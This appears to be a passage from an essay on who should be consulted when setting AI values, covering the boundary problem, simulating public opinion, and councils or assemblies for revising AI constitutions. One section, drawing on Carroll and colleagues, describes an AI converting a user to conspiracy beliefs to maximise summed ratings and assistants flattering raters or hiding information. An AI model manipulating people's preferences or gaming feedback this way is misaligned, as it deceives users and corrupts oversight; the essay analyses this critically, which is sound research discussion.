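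Baum concludes that designers who consult the public still have to make ethical choices, and that this weakens the case for consulting it. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is slightly overstated. A company that counts every adult in a country has still chosen whom to count, but it can defend that choice to people who dislike the result more easily than if it had counted only its own employees.

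### Everyone affected, or everyone subject to the decision

Political theorists call the choice of an electorate the boundary problem, and they usually give one of two answers. The first is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which would include many people who never use the product. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster benefits the passengers but pollutes the air for everyone else, so learning only from passengers gives the rest of the world no say.

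It is hard to say who should be counted, because the group of people affected depends on the decision. If an assistant refuses to discuss the voting age, hardly anyone outside the conversation will notice, but if it gives its opinion to millions of voters before a referendum, it may affect the whole country. The developer would therefore have to know which answer would win before it could say who should vote. It could instead count everyone who might be affected by any of the answers, but for a general-purpose assistant that is nearly everyone alive.

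The second answer is that the electorate should be everyone who has to live under the decision. Abiri (2024) argues along these lines in *Public Constitutional AI*. Abiri holds that when AI systems exercise authority, for instance by restricting speech or guiding the police, that authority needs the backing of a political community. A company that writes principles for the whole world doesn't have this backing. Abiri therefore wants the public in each jurisdiction to help draft a constitution for all frontier models that operate there. On this view, someone who applies for benefits through a government AI assistant has a stronger claim to a say than someone who can just close a chatbot, even if both use the same model.

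The two answers lead to different remedies when people around the world use a model whose constitution comes from Americans. If everyone affected should count, the electorate is much too small, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. A global survey would help, as long as it included people who don't use the model. If everyone subject to the decision should count, the American constitution may be legitimate in the United States but has no authority in India. A joint vote wouldn't give it authority there, because Indians and Americans don't govern themselves together. Separate national constitutions would solve that problem but would leave out people abroad whom the model affects, such as the victims of a fraud it helped someone commit.

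Both answers include people whom surveys usually leave out. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, as Baum notes, but Huang and colleagues surveyed only adults. A survey of adults about how an assistant should discuss voting at sixteen excludes the people the question is about. Future generations will also live with the consequences, but nobody can survey them.

Anyone who can choose the electorate can influence the result without changing the aggregation rule. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. A developer could influence the result by much milder means, such as recruiting participants in countries likely to agree with it.

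### Can a correct prediction replace asking?

If a developer could predict exactly what a new population would choose, and a specification only had to match that choice, asking people would add expense without improving the specification.

Revel and Pénigaud describe research on predicting or simulating people's views. Fish and colleagues (2023) and Tessler and colleagues (2024) collect some views from each person, then use language models to predict how that person would rate new statements. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) propose simulating a citizens' assembly and using its conclusions to align powerful AI systems.

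Predictions are fast and inexpensive, and they can cover thousands of questions, far more than any participant would have time to answer. Kris Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that AI makes it possible to gather and combine public opinion at a scale that was previously impossible, though he wants this to involve the public rather than replace it. A survey is also a prediction, because it uses the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen people to estimate the views of millions. Its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a model that was reliably within 2 points would be more accurate.

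But a developer can check the model's accuracy only against real answers, and a group that nobody has surveyed hasn't given any. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Such a model might well predict answers that are too secular for a religious country. Prediction can therefore extend a survey to more questions, but it is a poor substitute for the first survey of a new public.

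Lack of time is also a weaker reason than it used to be for not asking the public. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. These users were not a random sample of any population, but a company that can question so many people so quickly can hardly claim that it has no time to ask.

Some objections to predicting what the public would say apply even if the prediction is perfect. Revel and Pénigaud recount Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. Even if the computer always chose correctly, nobody else would have consented to its choice. Knowing for certain that my neighbour would lend me her car doesn't give me her permission to take it. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative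 Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace participation with algorithmic representations of what citizens would say.

People also change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, so a model would have to predict the discussion as well as the answers. People who have made a decision can reopen it if they regret it, whereas changing a decision made from a model's predictions depends on whether the next prediction reflects that regret.

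However, the objection about consent applies to most surveys too. The 1,002 Americans who took part in Collective Constitutional AI had no mandate to decide for anyone else, so other Americans consented no more than they would have if a model had predicted their answers. A survey does let participants say something nobody had thought to predict. To get closer to consent, a developer would need a body that the public recognises as entitled to decide and to reconsider.

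### When the assistant changes what people want

When people change their minds, developers can ask them again, but this works less well if the assistant caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a cognitive state θ, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, that the AI's actions can change. The person may judge the same action differently in different states, so the developer has to choose which state's judgments count.

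One option is to add up the person's satisfaction at each moment. Leaving outside circumstances aside, the total is

R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where aₜ is the AI's action at step t and R(θₜ, aₜ) is how the person rates that action at the time. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He hates this at first and rates the first step −100. Once he believes, he rates each further step +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

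Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states, where a change from the first to the second can't be reversed. An AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if people's average long-run satisfaction after it is higher than the best the AI could achieve without it.

The same thing can happen to a whole population. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with balanced overviews and 40% with opinions. An assistant that gives opinions satisfies 40% in the first year, but it changes enough people's preferences to satisfy 75% in each later year. Overviews would satisfy 60% every year. If we add up the yearly percentages, overviews lead by 120 to 115 after two years, but opinions lead by 190 to 180 after three. A new survey would then find that most people want opinions, and the developer would conclude that it had chosen well. Carroll and colleagues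 warn that retraining on new preferences may not help, because people whose preferences the AI has changed may ask for more of the same.

The developer could instead keep using the preferences people had at the start. But if Bob was already a believer then, this rule would require the AI to show him conspiracy theories forever, and pull him back if he ever changed his mind. Using the preferences people end up with is riskier still, because the AI can then ignore every objection they make along the way. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this last case. Raters judge a response after reading it, so an assistant can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

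Making the AI plan less far ahead prevents some kinds of influence but not others. Clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately but reduces trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgments count, and find that each one either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their own proposal, one of the eight, allows the AI to influence people only if, in every state they might be in, they would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the AI from doing anything.

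Another of the eight evaluates the AI by the preferences people would have had without it. A developer could estimate these by giving some randomly chosen people access later than others and comparing the two groups. If only the people with access came to prefer opinions, the assistant probably contributed to the change. The change isn't necessarily bad, since they may have learned something. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe harmful and welcome influence, so somebody still has to look at how people changed their minds.

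### Three ways to reopen a specification

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected people from across the United States. After a three-month briefing, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who collect at least 100,000 signatures. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The next council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could reconvene the council early if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate.

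A fixed term lets the public reconsider a constitution without anyone first having to admit that it has failed. But a council of 100 people is a small sample. Suppose 52% of Americans prefer one constitution to another, and this never changes. If the members voted as they would have before the briefing, two successive councils would have opposite majorities about 38% of the time. Choosing three constitutions reduces the problem, since both could be on the list. Frazier also expects large firms and other users to prefer models that meet the council's standard, so the choice could affect people abroad who had no part in it.

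Landemore wants to start faster and with more people. AI companies would first use their own platforms to consult people around the world, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss it with one another online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. Its task would be to set the pace of AI development. A global assembly was already being set up in March 2025, though with an initial focus on climate, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

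Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people who use these platforms may not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. Baum's use of the same history is less reassuring, since women had to wait until men agreed. An early draft can also stay in use after it is outdated. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a long-term problem. People might have used its conclusion to justify inaction for years.

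Developers can also revise their own documents, as Anthropic did in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen named reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Others included the Harvard legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock and a California judge, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Landemore objects that Anthropic did not consult the tens of millions of people who use Claude. The reviewers could contribute expertise, but nobody had chosen them to represent the public. Zittrain says Anthropic has been open that its document is not a constitution that flows "from the governed".

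Anthropic decides for itself when to revise Claude's constitution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that the company replaced the 2023 version partly because Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. The new version explains the reasons behind its guidance, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). This should make it easier for outsiders to argue that a reason no longer holds, though it doesn't oblige the company to listen. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the Harvard event that he imagines the constitution may change often.

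| Approach | Who is counted | What starts a new round | What the new round can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frazier | 100 randomly selected people in the United States | The end of a two-year term, or advances in AI that make a constitution inadequate | The council can keep, amend or replace the constitutions |
| Landemore | People who use AI platforms, then assemblies and a global assembly | The next, slower stage, if there is time for it | The global assembly can ratify, amend or supersede earlier texts |
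| Anthropic | Company staff, Claude models and invited reviewers | The company's own judgment | The company can change anything |

None of these triggers is a change in the population. A developer could add one by using the margin of the original vote. Suppose a share m of the old population supports a rule and newcomers make up a share s of the new one. Even if every newcomer opposes the rule, it keeps its majority as long as

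s < 1 − 1/(2m)

and the earlier users stay and don't change their minds. A rule with 55% support is safe until newcomers make up about 9% of users, and one with 70% support until they make up about 29%. If the number of users doubles because new people join, half of them are newcomers and no majority is safe. The developer could therefore ask again about closely contested rules first and leave the popular ones for later. To catch changes of mind among existing users, it would also have to repeat some questions at fixed intervals.

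Some events leave no time to ask the public again. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly in advance to set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had acted legitimately.
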